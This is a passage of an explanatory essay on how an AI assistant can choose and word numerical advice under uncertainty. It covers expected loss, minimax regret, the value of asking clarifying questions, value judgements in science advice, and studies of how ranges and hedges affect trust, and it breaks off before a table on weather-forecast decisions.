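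Jill should obviously give drug A. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, reports illustrative values from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial one and −100 for death. If drug A is certain to bring a partial cure, its expected value is 40. Drugs B and C each have a 50% chance of a complete cure and a 50% chance of death, so the expected value of each is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. Yet B and C each have a 50% chance of being the best drug, while A has no chance. An adviser who recommended whichever option was most likely to be best would therefore choose B or C, accepting a 50% chance of killing the patient to treat a rash.

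The same can happen with an oven. Suppose some vegetables need 200°C in an ordinary oven or 180°C in a fan oven, and the user can't find out which they have. If each type is equally likely, and a 20-degree error does more than twice as much harm as a 10-degree one, the best recommendation is 190°C, which is wrong for both ovens but close enough not to ruin dinner in either.

Objectivists such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson would object to saying that Jill ought to give drug A. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, whatever that person knows, so Jill ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure. But they don't want her to gamble. They separate doing wrong from deserving blame, and they agree that Jill would deserve blame for giving anything but A, while giving A would be wrong but blameless. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, compares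 this to taking someone else's jacket from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like one's own.

Kiesewetter replies that the distinction doesn't help Jill decide. She is asking what she ought to do, and the only thing she knows about the objectivist answer is that it isn't drug A. If she acted on that, she would rule out the one safe drug. Graham answers this sort of complaint by arguing that an objective theory can guide people if they combine it with a decision theory. Jill would use the moral theory to judge how good or bad each outcome would be, and the decision theory to choose when she doesn't know which outcome will follow.

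This disagreement matters less to someone giving advice than it seems to, because both sides think that giving drug A is the only reasonable choice. It is harder to say what an adviser who knows that C is the cure should tell Jill. Kiesewetter argues that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she acts, which includes anything an adviser tells her in time. The adviser can therefore truthfully say "You ought to give C." But if Jill has good reason to distrust the adviser, she should still give A. By the same reasoning, 190°C is poor advice for a user who could look at the oven first.

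### Choosing without a distribution

Sometimes nobody can defend any particular distribution. Suppose a baker is taking pies to a new fair and has no idea how many people will want one. Each pie costs £2 to make and sells for £5, and unsold pies are worthless. The table gives the baker's profit for three levels of demand. The figures in brackets are regrets, meaning how much more the baker would have made with the best choice for that level of demand.

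| Pies taken | 20 wanted | 60 wanted | 100 wanted | Lowest profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £60 (£0) | £60 (£120) | £60 (£240) | £60 | £240 |
| 60 | −£20 (£80) | £180 (£0) | £180 (£120) | −£20 | £120 |
| 100 | −£100 (£160) | £100 (£80) | £300 (£0) | −£100 | £160 |

Under the maximin rule, the baker picks the option whose worst outcome is best, and so takes 20 pies. Under minimax regret, the baker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, and so takes 60. People sometimes confuse the two rules, but according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), they lead to the same choice only in special cases. The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic", and the economist Charles Manski agrees that it can be unreasonable. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he explains that someone who has data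 from a medical trial but follows maximin may act as if the trial had never taken place.

Minimax regret is less pessimistic, but, oddly, adding an option can change which of the existing options is best. Suppose demand might also reach 200, while the baker's van holds only 100 pies. The best choice is still 60, because the baker can't sell more than 100 pies and the largest regrets stay the same. Now the baker borrows a van that holds 200. If demand reaches 200, taking 200 pies would earn £600, so the regret from taking fewer is larger than before. The largest regrets become £540 for 20 pies, £420 for 60, £300 for 100 and £360 for 200. The baker should now take 100 pies instead of 60 because taking 200 has become possible, even though 200 isn't the best choice.

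This violates a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not affect the choice between the others. Manski replies that following the principle is not a virtue in itself. He points out that when minimax regret picks out a single option, no other option is at least as good in every scenario and better in some. The rule also satisfies a weaker version of the principle. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains that a new option can't change the choice between the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on a version of this weaker condition.

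A more practical complaint is that extreme cases can determine the answer. The baker's calculation gives the same answer whether the chance of 200 customers is one in three or one in ten thousand. One of Smith's examples shows how much harm this can do, although she uses it to make a different point. Harry, a doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or give one of two treatments. Without treatment, the patient may lose the use of a foot, and with either treatment, the use of a hand, which Smith counts as far worse. Harry doesn't know any of the probabilities, but a senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value.

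Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would still choose to do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is the least bad. Minimax regret gives the same answer if the possible outcomes can occur in any combination. But to make the colleague's advice plausible, Smith supplies probabilities that the colleague might have had in mind: a 90% chance of losing the use of the foot without treatment, and a 1% chance of losing the use of a hand with one of the treatments. On those figures, Harry has accepted a probable injury to avoid a very unlikely one. He would have done better to press his colleague for even rough probabilities.

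An adviser who leaves far-fetched scenarios out of the table is judging their probability. Anyone who can do that can usually give rough quantiles too, and should then minimise expected loss. Minimax regret is more useful when the limits are firm but the probabilities between them are uncertain. If the van holds 100 pies and the fair's organisers have guaranteed to buy at least 20, the baker can take 60 without guessing how popular the fair will be.

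### When the conventional value is a good one

An assistant often has neither a good distribution nor firm limits, but knows what people usually do. For example, recipes for roast vegetables tend to give similar temperatures, and most software comes with default settings. Such a value can be a good recommendation even if nobody ever calculated its expected loss. If thousands of people have used it in similar circumstances, and many would have complained if it worked badly, their use has tested it.

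This argument depends on users being able to notice failures. Cooks can tell when parsnips are burnt, so a popular roasting temperature has probably survived a lot of criticism. Hardly anyone would notice that a default setting makes a program 10% slower, so the setting may have lasted only because nobody changed it. The people who chose the default may also have had different priorities. A software company might set a short timeout to protect its servers, which is little use to someone whose report takes two minutes to run. Some defaults are good simply because other people share them. Programs that connect to a PostgreSQL database use port 5432 by default, and another number would work no better and would have to be set in each program.

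An untested value can also be good enough if it is easy to correct. A user who sets a timeout to 30 seconds and sees in the logs that requests are failing can raise it to 60, having lost only a few requests and the time it took to notice and fix the problem. An assistant that spent ten minutes refining the first value might take more of the user's time than it saved.

Many mistakes are easy to correct in only one direction. A cook can put underdone parsnips back in the oven but can't unburn them. Under the quantile rule, the best starting value in such cases lies well towards the side that can be corrected, because errors on the other side are much worse. If the parsnips will probably take between 25 and 40 minutes, the assistant should tell the user to check them at 25. Doctors use similar reasoning when they start a patient on a low dose and increase it gradually, although a dose that is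 too low can also do harm.

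## Deciding between one value, a range and a question

An assistant that has found the best value given what it knows can name it, ask the user a question, search for a missing fact, or give a range and let the user choose. To decide, it should compare the expected loss from naming the value now with the expected loss after learning more, including the time and trouble that learning takes. If a question would lower the expected loss from a wrong value by 2 but add 3 in time and trouble for the user, the assistant should answer without asking.

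### What a bare range costs

Suppose that using a value a when x would have been best costs ½k(a − x)², where a larger k means that errors become serious more quickly. The assistant doesn't know x, but its distribution for x has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The error a − x is the sum of a − μ and μ − x. When we square it and average over x, the cross term vanishes because μ − x is zero on average, so the expected loss of using a is

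½k(a − μ)² + ½kσ².

As before, the best choice is the mean, which leaves an average loss of ½kσ². Suppose instead the assistant gives only a range of width w, centred on the mean, and the user picks from it at random. The difference u between the pick and the mean is equally likely to be anything from −w/2 to w/2, so the average of u² is (1/w) × 2(w/2)³/3 = w²/12. The first term is then ½k × w²/12, so the user loses a further kw²/24 on average.

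For "160 to 220°C", w is 60. Suppose a 10-degree error counts as a loss of 1, so k is 0.02, and the best temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so σ² is 300.

| What the user sets | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 190°C, the mean | 3 |
| A random temperature from the range | 6 |
| 220°C, because dinner is late | 12 |

A user who picks the middle of this range loses nothing extra, but the assistant could have saved them the arithmetic. With a lopsided distribution, the middle can also be a poor choice. The 80% range for the earlier database migration runs from about 1.4 to 11 hours, and its middle is 6.3 hours, over 50% longer than the median of 4 hours.

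A range can help when the user knows something relevant that the assistant doesn't, such as that their oven runs hot. Suppose users' picks average μ, have a standard deviation of s, and have a correlation of ρ with the best value. The expected loss is then ½k(σ² + s² − 2ρσs), which is lower than ½kσ² only if ρ is greater than s/(2σ). If the picks vary as much as the best temperature does, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. The picks of a cook who has used the same oven for years may reach that. Someone with a vague hunch, whose picks have a correlation of 0.3, would have an expected loss of 4.2 and would do better to set the oven to 190°C.

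Even a user's vague hunch has some value if they use it to adjust the assistant's central estimate only slightly. A bare range makes this difficult because it gives no starting point. "Set it to 190°C, but the best temperature could be anywhere from 160 to 220°C" gives a new cook a setting and lets an experienced one adjust it.

The same formula gives the range of acceptable choices. Setting the oven away from the mean adds ½k(a − μ)² to the expected loss. This amount does not depend on σ, so in this example any setting from 185 to 195°C adds at most 0.25, however unsure the assistant is about the best temperature.

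### What a question about the oven is worth

Now suppose the assistant is unsure only about the type of oven. It gives a 60% chance to a conventional oven, for which 200°C is best, and a 40% chance to a fan oven, for which 180°C is best. Too high a temperature is a worse error than too low a one, because burnt vegetables are worse than pale ones.

| Setting | Loss in a conventional oven (60%) | Loss in a fan oven (40%) | Expected loss |
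|---|---|---|---|
| 200°C | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 180°C | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 190°C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If an assistant assumed the more likely oven, it would recommend 200°C, the worst of the three settings. The best choice without further information is again the compromise, 190°C.

If the user could identify the oven with certainty, the expected loss would fall from 2 to 0. Asking is therefore worth at most 2, a ceiling that decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. Real answers are usually worth less. If users misidentify either type of oven one time in ten, the expected loss after asking is 0.6 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7, so the question is worth 1.3. The assistant should then ask only if the exchange itself adds less than 1.3 to the user's loss.

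*Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts from this theory that when mistakes would be serious, uncertainty should have the most effect on whether people ask. The table below keeps the same losses and changes only the chance that the user has a fan oven.

| Chance of a fan oven | Best setting without asking | Most that asking can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200°C | 0.5 |
| 40% | 190°C | 2 |
| 90% | 180°C | 0.5 |

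Doubling every loss would double the values in the last column. A good compromise, such as 190°C, makes asking less valuable. Without it, asking in the middle row would be worth up to 3.

Several recent systems use this calculation to decide when a language model should ask. *Value of Information* (2026) calls the choice the "clarify-or-commit problem". In its method, the assistant considers several things the user might want and estimates how likely each reply to a question would be in each case. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice to keep this manageable. The assistant then compares the expected result of its best action now with that of its best action after each possible reply. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question's value exceeds the penalty.

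REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), also asks only when asking has a higher estimated value than acting. One alternative in the paper keeps asking until its entropy, a measure of how spread out its beliefs are, has fallen by a set proportion. That rule ignores how serious a mistake would be, so an assistant using it could ask someone many questions about a minor detail, such as the shape of their roasting tin.

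### Why a conditional value usually does better

The assistant can often get the benefit of a question without asking it, by giving a value for each likely answer. "200°C, or 180°C in a fan oven" lets users who know their oven type choose the right setting immediately, with an expected loss of 0. Users who don't know and pick one of the two temperatures at random have an expected loss of 3.5. This conditional value therefore beats a plain "190°C" if more than about 43% of users know which oven they have.

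Adding "or 190°C if you can't tell" removes the problem. Users who can't tell now have an expected loss of 2, the same as with the plain compromise, and everyone else has a loss of 0. Asking would lead to the same settings, but users would have to reply and wait before turning the dial, whereas a conditional value only gives them one more line to read.

If a user might stop reading at the first number, the assistant can put the value with the lower expected loss first. For example, it can write "180°C in a fan oven, 200°C in a conventional one", because the expected loss is 3 if the user stops at 180 and 4 if the user stops at 200. When the answer depends on a fact with many possible values, such as the weight of a joint of beef, the assistant should give a rule instead of a list, such as "20 minutes per 500 g, plus 20 minutes".

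A question is better when the answer depends on several facts, or when one reply will settle many later values. If someone wants recipes for twelve dishes, asking once whether their oven has a fan spares them from reading two temperatures for each. A question is also better when the user needs help identifying their circumstances, because the assistant can explain where to look for the fan and respond to what the user finds.

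### What else affects the decision

More information helps less when the loss is flatter near the best value. With the squared loss used earlier, learning the best value exactly reduces the expected loss by ½kσ², and a question that removes half of the variance reduces it by half as much. If asking a question adds c to the loss, it can be worthwhile only when σ is greater than √(2c/k). This threshold is 10 degrees when k is 0.02 and c is 1, and 20 degrees for a dish less sensitive to temperature, with k a quarter as large.

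Asking is also less valuable when the user can see how things are going and make corrections. Suppose the cook looks into the oven after 15 minutes and adjusts the dial if needed. The loss might then fall to 3 for 200°C in a fan oven, 1 for 180°C in a conventional oven, and 1 for 190°C in either. The expected losses are then 1.2 for 200°C, 0.6 for 180°C and 1 for 190°C. The best recommendation is now "Set it to 180°C and check after 15 minutes", and a question is worth at most 0.6 instead of 2.

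Some choices can't be undone. If a user asks how many days of backups to keep, the company can shorten a 90-day period later, but it can't recover backups it deleted under a 30-day one. When storage is cheap and more information may arrive later, the assistant has a reason to recommend 90 days even if it thinks 30 will probably be enough. If the user insists on 30, asking about legal requirements is probably worth the delay.

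How much a delay matters depends on what the user is doing. A cook who needs to heat the oven now to feed hungry children may not want to answer a question about its fan, while someone planning next month's lunch can easily wait for a follow-up question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) counts interruption and waiting as the drawbacks of asking, and cites earlier research in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks. An agent that needs to know whether a report should use pounds or euros should ask before it builds forty tables. The answer is less useful afterwards because the agent would have to redo the work to apply it.

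Several agents may also need the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that, in this situation, searching for a missing fact leaves the person free to help with other tasks. However, searching takes the agent's time, and each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. An agent can also carry on with other parts of the job while it waits for a reply. If its user is asleep, it can choose a provisional timeout for the test system and leave the question for the morning.

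Asking only makes sense if the user knows the missing fact or can find it out, so a question is more useful for learning about their oven than about how parsnips brown. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question has no positive information value if its answer would not change the assistant's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. It is also not worth asking about a fact that can't change the choice, such as the exact attendance when the caterer sells only trays for 25.

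### When a form accepts only one number

A caterer's booking page might accept "45" as the number of meals but not "40 to 50" or "45 if it's sunny". AI agents often face the same restriction when they call tools, which are programs that require a specific value for each setting. An agent that controls a smart oven can't send it a conditional value. It has to either enter the compromise of 190°C, which has an expected loss of 2, or ask the user a question, which can reduce that loss by at most 2. If asking adds a loss of 0.5 and the user reliably knows their oven, the agent should ask. If it can't reach the user, it should enter 190°C.

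Leaving a box empty may also choose a value. If the booking page then orders the same number of meals as last time, the agent needs to know that number. In other cases, the agent may need permission more than information. The reply to "Shall I place the order for 45 meals?" may add nothing new about attendance, but it can authorise the agent to spend the host's money.

A form doesn't record the reasoning behind the value an agent enters, so the agent should tell the user about any assumption that would change the value if it were wrong. For example, an agent ordering catering might write, "I ordered 45 meals, assuming that about 40 guests will come and that you would rather have too much food than too little. The caterer accepts changes until Thursday." A host who has just heard that the whole choir is coming can then correct the order in time. Without the note, the host might assume that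 the agent already knew about the choir.

The record should also make clear that the agent chose the number. Otherwise another program, or the same agent a week later, may treat 45 as something the host said. If the form has separate boxes for expected guests and meals required, the agent should enter 40 in one and 45 in the other. Entering 45 in both could lead the caterer to add a second safety margin.

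Recording every assumption would make the useful ones hard to find. The host doesn't need to read that the agent assumed the venue would still exist. A good test for recording an assumption is whether the user might know that it is false and would want a different value if it were.

### Who should judge how bad a mistake would be

The oven calculation counted burnt vegetables as twice as bad as pale ones, and a different cook might disagree. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether experts should make such judgements for the people they advise. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid making them. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should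 demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free from defects.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is very probably free of active virus. This probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe, or unsafe, will give at least one of them the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey therefore proposed that scientists report the probability and let each person decide, or make a separate decision for each case.

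An assistant usually answers one person about one use, so it can decide each case separately. Jeffrey's objection to settling a question once for everybody doesn't apply to recommending an oven temperature to a particular cook, but it does count against assuming that a given error is equally bad for every cook.

Reporting only the probability can leave the user worse off. A cook who hears that the oven is "60% likely to be conventional" may well set it to 200°C, the option with the highest expected loss. To choose better, the cook would also need to know how badly vegetables burn at 200°C in a fan oven, which the assistant is more likely to know. The cook should judge how much burnt edges matter, but might not think of 190°C. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, notes that scientific advisers do much more than supply probabilities. They also propose actions and comment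 on which are likely to work.

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 60%, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he called Rudner's objection one of the weightiest difficulties for his view, and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

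In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker describes a later version of Rudner's reply, defended by the philosopher Heather Douglas and others. It holds that any estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, so offering one implies that the remaining error is unimportant, which is partly a judgement about consequences. Parker wonders whether an adviser who has done their best to represent the uncertainty also has a duty to weigh the consequences of getting it wrong, but leaves the question open.

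Parker also argues that climate scientists often don't know enough to justify a probability of 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39, and should give coarser estimates. A coarse estimate may be enough for a recommendation. In the oven example, 190°C is the best setting whenever the chance of a fan oven is between 20% and 60%, so an assistant that can only put the chance at around 30 to 50% can still recommend that setting.

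*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that advisers can keep their own values out of their findings by stating the uncertainty carefully. They can give ranges, say that something is possible or unlikely, or make a recommendation conditional on a value judgement. In the earlier lunch example, an assistant could say, "Order 45 meals if a hungry guest is four times as bad as a spare meal, or 40 if they are equally bad." This lets the host apply their own weighting, if they have one.

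Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion. She generalises his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results, and argues that advisers have to make value judgements for "deep-seated pragmatic reasons". Choosing words for a probability can force such a judgement. According to Parker, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used "likely" for probabilities of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. An expert who can say only that a probability is about 90% has to choose one of these terms, and may reasonably consider whether it would be worse to sound too sure or not sure enough. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a position between Jeffrey's and Steele's, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the methods add little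 further uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the report.

Even if advisers can't avoid every value judgement, it matters whose values they use. Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, discuss the view that scientists should say whatever they expect to have the best consequences for policy. On this view, scientists should keep quiet about their uncertainty if mentioning it would lead politicians to leave a dangerous pollutant unregulated. Blessenohl and Sarikaya object that scientists who skew their advice to fit their own moral view of a policy influence the decision unjustly. They would rather scientists said whatever will make the listener's beliefs most accurate, though they recognise that this could sometimes seem to require a lie.

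An assistant that recommended 40 meals because it disapproved of waste would skew its advice in a similar way. The host is paying for the food and has to face the guests, so the recommendation should weigh leftovers against a shortage as the host would. If the assistant doesn't know how the host would weigh them, it can assume a typical preference and say so: "Assuming you'd rather have leftovers than run out, order 45."

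### Does naming one value claim too much?

Manski criticises experts for "incredible certitude", meaning firm predictions based on assumptions they can't support. His examples in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* include "wishful extrapolation", where researchers use untenable assumptions to extend their findings, and "conventional certitude", where people generally accept a prediction that may not be true. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds the same faults in American debates about climate change. An assistant makes the same mistake if it says "42 guests will come" with little idea of who has accepted the invitation.

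The criticism doesn't apply to every firm recommendation. Manski faults Rudner and others for assuming that a scientist must either accept or reject a hypothesis. A decision-maker can instead keep several hypotheses open and choose an action by expected welfare, maximin or minimax regret. The assistant chooses 190°C this way, treating both types of oven as possible.

A recommendation of 200°C would deserve the criticism if the assistant chose it by assuming, without evidence, that the oven was conventional. The same number would be reasonable if the assistant had considered both types and found the chance of a fan oven to be below 20%. The user can't tell which happened from "200°C" alone, which is another reason to state an assumption that affects the value. The criticism also applies to claims that accompany a recommendation. "Order 45 meals" may be good advice, but "Order 45 meals, because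 45 people will come" adds an unsupported estimate.

A confidence threshold would be a poor way to guard against this fault. Medical researchers commonly recommend keeping the standard treatment unless a trial passes a statistical test that limits one kind of error to 5%. Manski objects that this convention ignores how much harm each kind of error would do. An assistant that refused to name a temperature until it was 95% sure of the oven type would make the same mistake. It is only 60% sure that the oven is conventional, yet 190°C has an expected loss of just 2. Hesitation can also do harm. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that expert knowledge may even have negative value if it is expressed so hesitantly that overstated claims push it aside. A cook who is told "160 to 220°C" may follow the next website that says 220.

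Sometimes the user doesn't have to settle on one value. Manski shows that splitting a population between two treatments can be the minimax-regret choice, and the same calculation works for software settings. Suppose a company with 1,000 servers is choosing between a 30-second and a 60-second timeout. It knows only that between 90% and 96% of requests will succeed with the shorter timeout, and between 84% and 98% with the longer one. If every server uses 30 seconds, the company could lose up to 8 percentage points compared with the better choice. If every server uses 60 seconds, it could lose up to 12. Using Manski's formula, the company would set the longer timeout on 8/(8 + 12) = 40% of the servers, which reduces the largest possible loss to 4.8 points. It can then compare the two groups after a week and move all the servers to whichever timeout works better.

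## Wording numerical advice: what ranges, round numbers and qualifiers do

An assistant that recommends ordering 45 meals could write "45", "about 45", "45, though anything from 44 to 50 would do" or "I'm not sure, but maybe 45". A host who follows any of these will place much the same order, but might trust some more than others. Psychologists have studied such differences in wording, mostly with advice from people and statistical models. Some experiments measure whether participants follow the advice, and others whether they trust it. A few measure whether participants make better decisions, which is what matters most to the host.

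### Adding a range to a best guess

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 online studies with 17,615 participants in the United States. Participants predicted a quantity, such as the total points in an American football game, and then saw an adviser's prediction. In most of the studies, they chose which prediction to submit and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The adviser was a statistical model in ten studies and a person in the other two.

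Some participants saw only the adviser's best guess, such as 45 points. Others saw the same best guess with a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed the advice more when it came with a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The difference was usually small. In the sports studies, a range led participants to choose the adviser's prediction about 3 percentage points more often. Most participants still kept their own predictions, even when the adviser's were more accurate on average.

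In the twelfth study, participants estimated how many of 100 people had given a certain answer in a survey, such as preferring politics to sports. Those who saw only the adviser's best guess, say 56, chose it over their own guess 34.8% of the time. Adding a 75% range, such as 50 to 62, raised this to 40.6%, and adding a 95% range, such as 46 to 66, raised it to 40.8%. Participants also rated the adviser's predictions as more accurate when they came with a range, although the best guesses were the same.

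The studies support saying "About 40 people will come, probably between 30 and 50" instead of "40 people will come". They don't support giving only the range, "30 to 50 people", because both groups received a single value.

A range may help by showing people whether their own number is plausible. In the twelfth study, when participants' estimates lay outside the adviser's 95% range, seeing the range made them more likely to take the advice (46.3% of cases, up from 36.3%). When their estimates lay inside it, they took the advice less often (28.2%, down from 31.7%), though this drop could be due to chance. A study about deaths from Covid-19 found a similar split, but several of the sports studies did not. This behaviour is reasonable, because a host who guessed 70 guests should reconsider after hearing "30 to 50", while one who guessed 43 has little reason to.

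A range also makes bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, Gaertig and Simmons gave participants random predictions that were less accurate than the participants' own. Participants chose these predictions 31.1% of the time without a range and 35.4% of the time with one. An assistant that adds a range only to sound credible could therefore do harm. The range has to come from a real assessment of the uncertainty, and the small language models tested on FermiEval were poor at producing one.

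### Doubting the forecast and doubting the forecaster

Earlier research suggested that advisers should sound as certain as possible. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, while the other's were too extreme. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone attributed this to a "confidence heuristic", by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

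Gaertig and Simmons questioned part of this account in an earlier paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. They varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the advice. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wording. An adviser might predict that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, with or without first saying "I am not sure". The adviser might instead give the Cubs a 57% chance, call them "more likely" to win, or predict a range for the total score in a basketball game.

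Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of advisers who gave probabilities or ranges, whom they sometimes rated more highly. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth Review, was that participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

The two sets of results fit together if people mainly want an adviser who seems to know the subject. Someone who gives the Cubs a 57% chance may know a lot about baseball, including that this game is close. An adviser who says "I'm not sure" suggests that someone better informed might have given a firmer answer. A related research poster, Løhre (2020), reports that leaders who expressed uncertainty about themselves seemed less competent than leaders who expressed uncertainty about the situation, while competence ratings were similar for the two kinds of certainty.

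This explanation is incomplete, because both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities and the students still preferred the more extreme ones. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that the preference depends partly on the listener. People who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed very predictable. An assistant usually can't tell which kind of reader it has, so it can't rely on either reaction.

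Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who make several predictions seem more expert if their confidence varies. This can hold even when the added variation lowers their average confidence. This finding counts against putting the same disclaimer on every answer. Someone planning a lunch learns more from "Two trays will be enough. I'm much less sure about the parking" than from a warning that all the figures are estimates.

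Claiming to be certain can backfire too, by making the speaker sound less confident. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies, with 2,784 participants, that compared plain statements with statements that included the word "certain". In one, a man in a pub says that the distance to a town is 50 miles, and another says he is certain that the distance to a different town is 50 miles. Most participants (58%) thought the man who made the plain statement sounded more confident. This may be because people don't usually say they are certain of something unless somebody doubts it.

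Participants also tended to read a number as a minimum when it was called "certain". Most took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean 200 or more. A host who reads "You'll certainly need 45 meals" might therefore order 50 to be safe. "Order 45 meals" is shorter and makes this mistake less likely.

These findings don't justify an assistant presenting its own ignorance as a fact about the world. If it doesn't know whether a caterer accepts late changes, "caterers vary" sounds more expert than "I don't know this caterer's policy", but hides the fact that the host could find out by phoning. The better wording tells the user what to do about the gap, even if it makes the assistant look less knowledgeable. Participants in Løhre's study said they preferred a leader who reported uncertainty honestly to one who played it down.

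### How uncertainty affects trust in a number

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested uncertain facts instead of forecasts. In one of their experiments, 1,200 people read a news report that unemployment in the United Kingdom had fallen. The reports differed only in how they expressed the size of the fall. The table compares some of the wordings with the plain figure of 116,000.

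| Wording | Did the number seem more uncertain? | Did readers trust the number less? |
|---|---|---|
| "an estimated 116,000" | No | No |
| "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | Yes | No |
| "between 17,000 and 215,000" | Yes | Yes |
| "116,000 (±99,000)" | Yes | Yes |
| 116,000, with a sentence saying that there is "some uncertainty around this figure" | Yes | Yes |

"No" here means no statistically significant difference. A central figure with a range did better than the range alone, which supports naming a value. However, the ± version contains the same information and did worse, although it did not significantly lower trust in another experiment. With about 150 readers for each wording, some of these differences may be due to chance.

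The difference in trust between numerical ranges and verbal statements of uncertainty is more reliable. Pooling four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a central figure with a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain lowered it by 0.55. The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people behind the figure, while the range had no clear effect on trust in them.

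In a test on the live BBC News website, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those shown the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure about as much as the others did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested Covid-19 statistics on 10,519 participants in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source.

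A range slightly lowered trust here but made people more likely to follow advice in Gaertig and Simmons's studies. One likely reason for the difference is that people know a football score is hard to predict, whereas many readers assume an official statistic is exact and learn from the range that it isn't. Trusting the figure a little less is then reasonable, as van der Bles and colleagues point out. An assistant shouldn't try to keep trust as high as possible if the number doesn't warrant it.

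Readers can't tell from "it could be somewhat higher or lower" how much less to trust a figure. Ranges don't entirely solve this. In another experiment, doubling or halving the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed, perhaps because readers didn't know whether 70,000 either way was a lot for an unemployment total. An assistant can make the size of an error meaningful by giving its consequence, as in "If all 50 come, you'll be five meals short."

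People who are told only that nobody knows may invent a number. McDowell and Kause (2021), in *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats*, gave people information about a treatment as a single estimate, a range, two conflicting estimates, or a statement that evidence was lacking. Ranges and conflicting estimates did no detectable harm compared with the single estimate. People who read that evidence was lacking still estimated that the treatment would improve outcomes by 30 to 50% compared with a placebo. Similarly, a cook who is told only "it depends" may guess an oven temperature, because they have to choose one.

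### Whether people make better decisions

People may trust advice and still use it badly. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, argued that people decide better when a forecast includes its uncertainty. In one such experiment, described by LeClerc (2014) in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 nights, they could spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt, or save the money and risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting saves money on average when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

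Every student saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage ("a 20% chance") or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). Others saw a recommendation to salt or not to salt from a computer system that applied the 17% rule correctly. The table shows the expected extra cost per night of the students' choices compared with the best possible policy, and how much the students trusted the forecasts.

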